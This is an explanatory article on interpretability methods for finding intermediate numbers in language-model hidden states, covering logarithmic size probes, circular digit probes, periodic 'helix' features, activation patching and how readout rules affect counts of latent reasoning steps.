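# Approximate, sign-only and order-of-magnitude encodings of intermediate numbers in language models

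## Intermediate numbers in hidden states, and what counts as finding one

A language model that works through a calculation writes out some of the intermediate numbers. Others, if they exist at all, are only in its hidden states, the vectors of activations that the model computes at each layer. Researchers have several tools for finding these unwritten numbers, but the tools often recover only part of a number, such as its rough size or its last digit.

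Suppose a model answers a problem that has 23 × 17 = 391 as an intermediate step, but never writes 391. One probe (a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states) returns about 400. A second probe, trained to predict the last digit, returns 1, and a third, trained to predict the sign, returns "positive". None of the probes returns 391, but 400 is only 2.3% too high, and together with a last digit of 1 it leaves few candidates besides 391 and 401. The sign rules out very little. Counting how many steps of a worked solution a model went through requires a rule for scoring partial results like these, and the count depends on the rule.

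### Layers, positions and tokens

A model cuts its input into tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a position. At every position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, which each layer updates by addition. In simplified form, the update that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of methods for studying model internals is:

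new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at a single position. A hidden state is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen2.5-7B, which several experiments below use, has 28 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens gives 1,400 hidden states in which to look for 391. States at positions before the "17" can be ruled out, because these models attend only backwards and those states cannot depend on the 17.

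The vector's content changes from layer to layer. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

Models split numbers into tokens in different ways, which affects what value a single token stands for. Levy and Geva (2024) note in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit. So 391 is one token for Llama 3 and three for Mistral. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models with the single-digit group, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models with the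 group that has tokens of up to three digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut longer numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, according to Singh and Strouse (2024) in *Tokenization counts*, so 1391 becomes 139 and 1. The token 139 therefore stands for 1,390 in 1391 but for 139,000 in 139000.

How a tokenizer splits numbers determines what a model must have ready before it writes each token. A model with a token for 391 needs the whole number before it can write anything. A single-digit model needs only the 3 and can leave the 9 and the 1 to later passes, a difference that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes as learning two different tasks. A probe's failure to find the last digit just before the answer begins is therefore more surprising in Llama 3 than in Mistral. Negative answers raise a similar problem, because the model has to produce a minus sign before any digit. In *CODI*, a method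 for training models to reason in hidden states instead of words, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the state just before the answer as a training target, and performance improved when they removed cases with negative answers.

### Probes, projections and interventions

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant. To predict a digit, it computes ten scores and picks the highest. To predict size, it outputs one number, which might be the base-10 logarithm of the result. An output of 2.60 would then mean 10 to the power 2.60, or about 398. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained a separate linear probe for every combination of layer, position and variable in their arithmetic problems. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 new ones that shared no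 equation with the training set. Otherwise, a probe could memorise that 2 + 3 goes with 5.

A circular probe places the ten digits around a circle. Levy and Geva map a digit t to the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

and fit a matrix with two rows that sends the hidden state as close as possible to that point. They then convert the angle of the output back into a digit. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so the last digit of 391 belongs at 36 degrees. If the probe's output is (0.70, 0.60), its angle is about 41 degrees, and the nearest digit is 1. The hundreds and tens digits have probes of their own, with targets at 108 and 324 degrees. On the circle 9 and 0 are neighbours, while a probe that predicted the digit as a plain quantity would put them at opposite ends.

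A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more nonlinear layers. It can recover information that a linear probe misses, but a flexible enough probe can also compute the target itself from other information in the state. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using the simplest probe that works. They also recommend a control in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy on those labels is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones.

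Every probe score should also be compared with its chance level, the score of a guess that uses no information about the particular result. For a last digit, chance is higher than one in ten when some digits are more common than others. In a check in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a last-digit probe scored 40.8%, exactly the same as always guessing the most common digit in the set.

Vocabulary projection needs no training. The researcher takes a hidden state from a middle layer, multiplies it by the model's own unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This is usually called the logit lens. It works best when the middle layer stores information in the format the output layer expects, which it often doesn't. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for this by first applying a matrix that estimates how changes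 at that layer affect the final layer on average. Both methods return single tokens. Llama 3 has a token for 391, so the whole number can appear in the list, but Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the researcher may find a 3, a 9 or a 1 and have to work out whether they belong together.

In a causal intervention, the researcher changes a hidden state partway through the model's run, which probes and projections leave untouched, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The common form is activation patching. For example, the answer to 23 × 17 − 100 is 291. The researcher runs the model on 23 × 18 − 100, stores a hidden state, and writes it over the matching state in the original run. If that state carries the product and the rest of the model uses it, the answer should move towards 314. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides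 in the Hidden States*, patch in this way between two runs on the same question, one in which the model writes out its reasoning and one in which it answers directly.

Narrower interventions, which change only part of the vector, are better suited to partial information. Levy and Geva reverse a number's hidden state along the two directions found by a circular probe. This half turn around the circle adds 5 to one digit, modulo 10, and should leave the others unchanged. Applied to the tens digit of 391, it should produce 341. To make the effect visible, they use prompts of the form "391 + 0 =", where the output repeats the number.

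### From readouts to a step count

To count steps, a researcher starts from a reference solution, which is a step-by-step worked solution to the same problem. GSM8k-Aug, a collection of 385,000 school arithmetic problems that Shen and colleagues used for training, stores its solutions as bare equations such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24. The researcher searches the hidden states for each intermediate result, applies a rule to the readouts, and counts the steps that pass. Under Shen and colleagues' simple rule, a result passes if it is among the top five tokens of a vocabulary projection.

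*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Projecting a small model's hidden states gave 30, 40 and 70, in that order, as the top tokens at three positions, so every step passes even under a strict rule. The list headed by 30 also contained the near misses 20, −20 and 300, and the one headed by 70 contained 74 and 370. A top token of 300 would have had the right leading digit but been ten times too large, while a top token of 74 would have been within 6% of the right number.

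Besides choosing a rule, researchers have to decide where to look. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compare each hidden step only with a fixed stretch of the reference solution, while the search in the Carmen example covers all the positions before the answer. There may also be more than one good reference solution. A model could compute 23 × 17 by splitting 23 into 20 and 3 and adding 340 + 51, and a count based only on 23 × 17 = 391 would miss both 340 and 51. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allowed for this by adding other valid solutions, which gave them between one and ten per problem.

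Counting also requires a separate judgment for each problem. A probe accuracy of 90% describes a whole test set and doesn't show which problems the probe got right.

The main reason to make such counts is that some models solve problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a person overseeing them with no text to check. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of meaningless dots between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, the accuracy of one large model, DeepSeek V3, rose from 31% to 61%, but a reader can't tell from the dots how the model solved them. Latent reasoning models raise the same problem by design, because they feed hidden states back in as input where other models would write words. A step count is meant to show whether such a model still goes through the expected steps or gets its answer some other way. Kudo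 and colleagues asked whether models that do write their reasoning already have the answer in their hidden states before they begin. If they do, the written steps may have had no part in producing it.

### Present, computed, used

Finding a number in a hidden state shows that the information is there, but not that the model computed the number or that anything later in the run depends on it.

A probe can score low on a property that is present in the hidden state, although researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is absent, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*. Merin tested this with digits that were known to be in the prompt. Merin made ten copies of a question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then subtracted the average hidden state of the ten from each, which removes everything the copies have in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on what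 remained recovered the digit 85% of the time on average at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe, applied to one prompt at a time, recovered it between 13% and 27% of the time, depending on the layer.

A probe can also succeed when the model has not computed the number. Every token that Merin varied left a trace in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. For 23 × 17, a hidden state near the answer may well contain copies of the 3 and the 7. The last digit of the product depends only on those two digits, and a multilayer probe with enough examples can learn the hundred-entry table of digit products. It would then return the correct last digit, 1, even if the model had not multiplied anything. Merin therefore gives the same probe only the input digits and credits the model only with performance above that baseline. Any improvement may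 still come from some general mixing of the inputs, so Merin also compares pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, to see whether the hidden state follows a + b for addition and a − b for subtraction.

Testing whether a model uses an intermediate number calls for an intervention, and the result is seldom a clear yes or no. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of addition problems and moved the stored activations at 100 dots from one problem into the other. The first problem's answer rose from about rank 96 to about rank 11 among the candidate outputs, but became the output in only 13% of pairs. The activations at the dots therefore carried information the model used, though usually not enough to determine the answer.

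A model can also hold the same number at two positions but use it at only one. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that asked for the capital of the country a given city is in, so the model needed the country but did not write it. At the city's last token, swapping in the hidden state from a city in a different country changed the answer to that country's capital in more than 80% of prompts. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards, yet swapping the entire state there changed nothing through layer 20. A count based on readouts alone would fully credit the step at a position where the model was not using it.

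## Size stored on a logarithmic scale

A probe that returns about 400 when the true result is 391 has usually learned to predict the number's logarithm. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, introduced the version that later studies build on. From a hidden state h, their probe computes

predicted log2(x) = w · h + b

Ridge regression fits the weights w and the constant b by minimizing the squared difference between the prediction and log2(x), plus a small penalty for large weights.

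The logarithm matters because the numbers in this experiment had between two and ten digits. If the probe predicted the numbers themselves, almost all of the squared error would come from the longest ones, and the rest would have little effect on training.

If a probe's output for the base-2 logarithm of x is too high by e, the readout is x × 2^e, so the relative error is 2^e − 1 whatever the size of x. For example, the base-2 logarithm of 391 is 8.611. An output of 8.640 is 0.029 too high and gives 399, which is off by 8, or 2%. The same 0.029 error on 39,100,000 is also 2%, but it amounts to about 800,000. A probe with a constant error on the log scale can therefore get small numbers exactly right after rounding and still be far off on large ones.

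### How precisely probes read size

Zhu and colleagues generated 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and gave them to two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B. At every layer they trained separate probes for the two numbers being added, each at the number's last digit, and for the sum, at the last token of the prompt. Only the sum resembles an intermediate result, because it is not in the prompt. Its probe was trained to predict the sum the model went on to write, even if that sum was wrong.

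The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, but they recovered the numbers themselves much less accurately. At every layer, fewer than half of the readouts came within 1% of the true value.

A strong correlation is easy to reach on these numbers because most of the variation in log2(x) comes from how many digits a number has. A probe that used only the digit count would account for about 99% of the variation (an R² of about 0.99), with typical errors of a factor of 1.8. As a control, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number with as many digits as the two in the problem and trained probes to predict it from the same hidden states. That number did not appear in the problem, so these probes could succeed only through the digit count. The probes for the real numbers consistently had smaller errors, so the hidden states contained more information about size than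 the digit count alone provides.

At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe mostly detected a number's length and gave nearly the same prediction for numbers with the same digit count. Its predictions were close to the true values around layer 10 but had become noisy again by layer 30. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate from the length and then refines it. The estimate also grows with each digit. In 12345678, a probe at the 3 recovers roughly 123 and a probe at the 4 roughly 1,234, but fewer estimates fall within 1% of the true value as the number gets longer.

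A small nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one, which the paper presents as evidence that the encoding is linear or close to it. The hidden state could still contain the missing digits. Changing the last digit of a six-digit number shifts its base-2 logarithm by at most about 0.00013, so learning that digit would barely reduce the squared log error the probe is trained on.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained the same kind of probe on numbers in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². For Mistral 7B, the median absolute error on the log scale, converted to a relative error, was 2.3% on comparison questions with a fixed wording and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. R² fell from above 0.998 to 0.51.

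The 2.3% figure is close to a best case. Yuchi and colleagues attribute it to probes that fit one very specific prompt format. Even with that wording, a probe trained on ordinary notation reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation reached only 0.34 on ordinary notation.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, labelled numbers in web text with the integer part of their base-10 logarithm and trained linear probes on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The probes explained more than 93% of the variance on their training examples but only 54% to 69% on new ones. After averaging the hidden states in each size class, the researchers needed four or five directions to capture 90% of the variation between the averages. A single direction for size may therefore be a product of uniform test prompts,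 with size information spread over more of the vector when contexts vary.

### From a log error to the chance of a right readout

The median relative error and the shape of the error distribution together determine the chance that a readout is exactly right, or close. Suppose the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, centred on zero, and the true result is 400.

A median error of 2.3% corresponds to 0.0227 in natural logarithms. In a normal distribution, half of all errors lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 0.0227 / 0.6745 = 0.0337. The readout rounds to 400 only if it lies between 399.5 and 400.5, which allows a log error of about 0.00125 either way, or 0.037 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 3%. To be within 5%, the readout has to lie between 380 and 420, which is from 1.52 standard deviations below the centre to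 1.45 above it. The chance of that is about 86%.

A median error of 19.06% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.259. The readout is then within 5% of the true value about 15% of the time and exactly right about 0.4% of the time.

The chance of being within 5% doesn't depend on the size of the result, but the chance of being exactly right falls quickly as results grow:

| True result | Exactly right, 2.3% median error | Exactly right, 19% median error |
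|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 99% | 37% |
| 40 | 29% | 4% |
| 400 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

For 100 intermediate results near 400, the same probe reading the same hidden states would get about 3 right if scoring requires the exact number and about 86 right if it allows an error of up to 5%. The difference would be smaller on school arithmetic problems, because many of their results are below 50.

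The real errors probably have longer tails than the normal distribution assumed here. Normal errors with a median of 2.3% would give an R² above 0.9999 on numbers of two to nine digits, the range in Yuchi and colleagues' questions, but they report only that it was above 0.998. If the real figure is close to that, some readouts missed by much more than a normal distribution would predict. Large misses are even more likely on the scientific papers, where the probe left about half of the variation in log size unexplained. Both medians also come from numbers that the model had just read in its prompt, so they don't measure how well a probe can read a result that the model has to work out, which could be harder.

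### Separating the exponent from the rest

A size probe can also predict a number's exponent and scaled value separately, as in scientific notation, where 391 is 3.91 × 10². Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, built a probe of this type because ordinary regression worked badly on targets of very different sizes. A classifier predicts the whole part of log10 of the absolute value, which is 2 for 391. A second network predicts the number divided by the matching power of ten, here 3.91, and the probe multiplies this prediction by that power. The second network can output negative values, which a probe for log2(x) can't represent.

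Llama-2-7B was given sequences of numbers from artificial time series, with values between −1 and 1 in the narrowest set and between −10,000 and 10,000 in the widest. A probe predicted the exponent of the next number from the hidden states of the last eight layers at the final comma, before the model had written any of that number's digits. It was right more than 90% of the time. Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so the exponent of a long number depends on when the model stops writing digits or places a decimal point, several tokens later. The hidden states at the comma already contained some information about when that would happen.

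The probe in this experiment predicts the exponent of the model's own next output. Its targets were the number the model would write if it always took the likeliest token, and the mean and median of 100 sampled continuations. These are forecasts, which may be wrong, rather than intermediate results of a calculation. The exponent is also often easy to guess from the earlier values, since a series with values in the thousands will probably continue in the thousands. A fair baseline would be the accuracy of a probe given only those earlier values.

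Piskorz and colleagues tested their probe's finer detail against two simple baselines. On series between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's average forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for repeating its last value. The probe had therefore picked up more than the general level of the series. In a second experiment, they trained probes to predict the spread of the model's sampled answers. Intervals meant to cover 90% of the samples covered about 91%, but coverage dropped to 68% when probes trained on artificial series were applied to real data.

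### Distances between numbers

A successful log-scale probe shows that one direction in the hidden state tracks log size. A vector with thousands of entries can contain many other patterns, so the probe is weak evidence about how the model spaces numbers overall. Several studies have therefore measured the distances between the hidden states of different numbers.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) prompted language models with numbers from 1 to 20 and others clustered around powers of ten. Each prompt gave a few examples of a number equal to itself, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They read the hidden state at that equals sign and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which, without using the numbers' values, finds the direction along which the states vary most. The average positions of the clusters along this direction form a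 number line.

The spacing of the line is described by a fitted factor β, where each gap between neighbouring clusters is β times the previous one. β would be 10 if the line were evenly spaced in the numbers themselves, and 1 if it were logarithmic, because all the gaps would then be equal. Across six models, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. Mistral 7B was almost exactly logarithmic, with a β of 1.05. Pythia-2.8B had the lowest value, 0.54, which means it squeezed large numbers together even more than a logarithm would. LLaMA-3.1-8B had a β of 1.14, but this means little because the line barely kept the numbers in order.

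Longer numbers take up more tokens in most of these models, which alone could arrange them along a line. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings of the same lengths. The main direction explained 16% to 24% of the variance for letters, compared with 31% to 60% for numbers. But in Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings lined up by length nearly as neatly as the numbers did by size, so part of the number line in those models may come from token count.

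*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) uses methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size, so someone who can just tell 10 from 12 could just tell 100 from about 120. A logarithmic scale has this property, because 10 and 12 are as far apart on it as 100 and 120.

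Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five simple sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number, and measured the distance between every pair, 325 in all. Two formulas then competed to predict these distances:

linear: distance = a + b × |n1 − n2|

logarithmic: distance = a + b × |log n1 − log n2|

In the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was clearest, the logarithmic formula had an R² of .83 to .88, and the linear one had an R² of .14 to .32. The logarithmic formula fit better at all 16 layers in the upper half of that model, and at all 16 in Mistral 7B. It also fit better than the linear formula in Qwen2.5-7B, though the fit was weaker.

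Digit count could also explain the distances, since 1,000 is both larger and longer than 10. When Cacioli separated the two, log size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances and digit count for 8% to 15%. The choice of numbers limits what this result can show about exact values. Of the 26 numbers, 17 have more than one digit, and 16 of those end in 0, so the test had little chance of detecting whether the representation also kept track of the last digit. Rank correlations, which supplied part of the evidence, can't be used to distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that compress large numbers.

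Digit count also adds distance between numbers at the points where it changes. Cacioli's second study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), compared numbers on either side of 10 and of 100 in six models. A formula with a fixed extra distance for pairs that straddle the boundary fit better than the purely logarithmic one at every layer in the main range of every model. Around 10, crossing the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance, depending on the model. The extra distance disappeared at 15 and nearly disappeared at 150, where the number of digits stays the same.

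Llama 3 also showed the effect, although it encodes 9 and 10 as one token each, so the effect doesn't require a change in token count. The hidden state therefore moves further between 99 and 101 than the 2% difference in size would suggest. A size probe trained on numbers of many lengths may partly follow such jumps, as the probe at LLaMA-2-7B's first layer did.

The compression may come from the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones. The first of Cacioli's studies found that the frequency of an integer n in half a million web documents falls roughly as n to the power −0.77. A system that gives more room to common values would spread small numbers out and squeeze large ones together. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, compared nine models from four training collections. Models whose training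 text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed lines compared numbers more accurately. These are correlations, and none of these studies tested the cause by retraining a model on altered number frequencies.

### Logarithmic or linear

Papers appear to disagree about whether models store numbers linearly or logarithmically, largely because they use the word "linear" in two ways. Zhu and colleagues called the encoding linear because a linear function of the hidden state predicts it, but in all their experiments that function predicted log2(x). Cacioli says they found that linear targets fit better than logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues never compared the two. A logarithmic scale that a linear probe can read is consistent with both papers.

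The range of numbers tested explains another part of the disagreement. A logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. For whole numbers from 300 to 500, a straight line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm, while from 1 to 1,000 it accounts for only about 77%. A probe for raw values can therefore do well on a narrow range even if the model's spacing is logarithmic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) fits linear regressions to the raw values in number sequences and finds that the last number in a sequence, and the difference between the first two, can be read linearly at particular tokens. This shows that the values are available at those tokens, but not how the model spaces numbers across several orders of magnitude.

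The measured spacing also depends on whether the analysis is supervised. AlQuabeh and colleagues also used partial least squares, which looks for a direction related to the numbers' actual values. On Mistral 7B, the spacing factor rose from 1.05 with PCA to about 15 with partial least squares, though the second estimate has a very wide uncertainty. Both analyses used the same prompts, but the best layer was chosen separately for each. Because partial least squares is fitted to the raw values, it favors a direction along which they are evenly spaced, even if most of the variation in the hidden states follows another pattern.

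In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) compared the two scales directly by training probes for both on the same hidden states. The logarithmic gap between two measured quantities was easier to decode than the plain gap. Given this result and the distance measurements, a compressed scale better describes rough size across wide ranges. Whether the compression is exactly logarithmic remains open, but the spread of β between models suggests that it often isn't.

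Neither description covers everything a hidden state contains about a number. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) finds wave-like patterns in the vectors that models assign to number tokens, with nearly the same structure in different model families. According to that paper, how accurately a model seems to encode numbers depends on whether the probe accounts for this structure. Levy and Geva's circular digit probes use such repeating patterns, which a log-scale probe misses.

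### Whether models use the size

Zhu and colleagues tested the size direction in Mistral 7B by adding a vector along the probe's weights to the hidden states at six consecutive layers while the model wrote the answer to a four-digit addition. Adding it at layers 14 to 19 made the model write a larger number than before in 73% of 1,000 problems. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. Adding the vector at the last layers left this answer unchanged, and adding it at the first layers produced gibberish. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction influences size, but not that adding a vector of a given length multiplies the answer by a predictable factor.

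Another of their experiments shows that a model can leave a number's size unused even when a probe can read it from the hidden state. For 5678 + 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the 8 with the one from the last digit of 9999. A probe at that position reads the whole number so far, so after the swap it should read about 9999. If the addition used this running value, the answer should have become 11233. The model instead answered 6913, which is 5679 + 1234, so the swap had changed only the last digit. At that layer and position, the addition depended on the digit, and the size of the whole number had no visible effect.

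Cacioli's interventions suggest that directions encoding size affect the model's output more at an early layer than at later ones. The prompts asked for rough comparisons, such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight. Shifting the hidden state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the log-size direction at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. In the second study, intervening on a direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest had an effect on the model's confidence more than 30 times larger at layer 5 than at layer 16.

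The contrast was weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at the layer with the clearest spacing. The results also call for caution because Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted just as well. A late layer could also use size in a way that a shift along one line doesn't disturb. Still, the layer where size is easiest to see is a poor guide to the layer where it affects the answer.

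A linear classifier can also often tell which of two numbers is larger from a model's hidden state when the model itself answers wrongly. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, with one number in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always named the second number. All the models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation.

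The models encoded which of the two numbers was larger more accurately than the rough sizes alone would allow. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the size probe's outputs for the two numbers, accuracy began to drop once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and reached chance when they were within about 15%. The classifier trained directly on the ranking was more accurate for close numbers, and much more accurate in four of the seven models. Those four models had probably compared the numbers internally, even though they often failed to report the result. The sign of a difference depends on which operand is larger, so a model might encode the sign of a subtraction's result more reliably than its encoding of the operands' sizes would suggest.

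Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions narrowed the gap, raising average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%, though one model got slightly worse. Adding the size probe's error instead made no difference, perhaps because that probe was already very accurate on these questions.

Sasaki and colleagues studied comparisons that seem to require an intermediate result, such as converting 110 cm to 1.1 m to decide whether it is longer than 1.2 m. Qwen3-4B was accurate when the lengths were far apart and much less so when they were close. On the close pairs, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variance in the model's preference, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The model could therefore answer many of the easier questions correctly without the conversion. Interventions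 on the lengths in a common unit changed its answers more often than chance, so some trace of the converted size was present. However, interventions on the differences between the numbers and between the units worked better at every layer reported.

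## Digits and repeating features

The last digit of a long number barely changes its logarithm, so training a probe on log size does little to make it learn that digit. Levy and Geva instead trained a separate probe for each decimal digit. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B every whole number up to 2,000 as a bare string and stored the hidden state at its last token in each layer. They fitted the probes on 1,800 of these numbers and tested them on the other 200.

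### The circular digit probe

A circular probe maps the hidden state to a point on a circle and reads one digit from the point's angle. Each layer has one probe for each digit position, and joining their digits gives the number.

Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, the same method's accuracy was below 20%. Among those other bases, accuracy was highest in base 5, probably because a number's last one, two or three decimal digits determine its remainder modulo 5, 25 or 125, and so its lowest base-5 digits. Levy and Geva also tested a single probe that had to read the whole number at once, with all 2,000 values placed on one circle. It was right less than 1% of the time.

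Much of this gap comes from the precision each version needs. Ten digits on a circle get 36 degrees each, so a digit probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit. With 2,000 values, each gets 0.18 degrees. A probe that is 2 degrees off gives an answer 11 away from the true value, which is close in size but counts as wrong.

Levy and Geva suggest that models benefit from the same tolerance. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a number line but is too small to move any digit to its neighbour on a circle. As evidence, they had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time. Most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. Noise on a number line would mostly produce near misses. However, a dropped carry also gives an error of exactly 10 or 100, so faulty addition could also explain the pattern.

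In a second task, the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 92% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, 97% for the tens and 94% for the last digit. A model that relied only on rough size would have done worst on the last digit.

The interventions gave weaker results than the probes. For every number from 0 to 999, Levy and Geva rotated the representation of one digit halfway around its circle at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, which should add 5 to that digit. The output changed exactly as intended in 15% of cases for the hundreds and last digits and 10% for the tens digit. It missed by about one step of the altered digit in 47% to 50% of cases. For the hundreds digit, one step is 100, so a random number below 1,000 would come that close nearly a fifth of the time.

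Still, a random replacement would produce the exact target only 0.1% of the time, and a shift along a linear size direction did so less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but either other parts of the hidden state must also carry the number, or some of the information must have moved to later positions before layer 3.

### Periodic features

The last digit repeats every 10 numbers, which makes its circle a periodic feature with a period of 10. A periodic feature with period T places a number n at

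(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

and its angle gives the residue, the remainder of n after division by T. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found such features in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. Every possible answer up to 520 is a single token in this model, so they could convert a layer's output into a score for each candidate answer. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different periods, showed that the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

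For 15 + 93 = 108, the wave with period 2 peaks at every even number, and the wave with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. The longest wave, with period 520, has one broad peak near the answer. It falls by less than 0.01% from 108 to 109, so it can't identify 108 on its own, because a slight shift would move its peak to a different number. The wave with period 2 falls from its highest value to its lowest over the same step. The sum of the five strongest waves is highest at 108.

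The features come from pre-training. In many pre-trained models, Zhou and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to its input tokens. When they trained the same network on addition from random starting weights, it developed no such features and was less accurate. Giving it pre-trained embeddings raised its test accuracy to 100%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined several periodic features with a straight line. They model the hidden state for a number a as

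h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix with nine columns. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one rise. To fit C, they reduced the hidden states to 100 dimensions with PCA, ran a linear regression on the nine terms, and converted the result back to full size. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so that feature only separates odd from even.

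"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix formula on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums a + b of two numbers from 0 to 99. During a run on a different problem, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the first number with the formula's version of the state for a, and measured how much the score of the right answer to a + b rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 8.34 with the real hidden state, 7.21 with the helix, 6.13 with nine PCA directions and 3.09 with a polynomial.

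The circles still reached 6.83 without the straight line that represents size. On numbers from 0 to 99, the circle with period 100 gives every number its own position, so the experiment can't show how much the line matters for larger numbers. GPT-J's hidden states also change abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to two-digit numbers doesn't simply extend to 391.

The helix did worse than PCA on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 against PCA's 6.65. Models therefore seem to use structure beyond the helix for some operations.

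### Rebuilding 391 from a residue and a rough size

The periods in the helix narrow down 391 to different degrees:

| Period | Residue of 391 | Angle | Gap between neighbouring residues | Numbers from 0 to 999 with this residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° | 500 |
| 5 | 1 | 72° | 72° | 200 |
| 10 | 1 | 36° | 36° | 100 |
| 100 | 91 | 327.6° | 3.6° | 10 |

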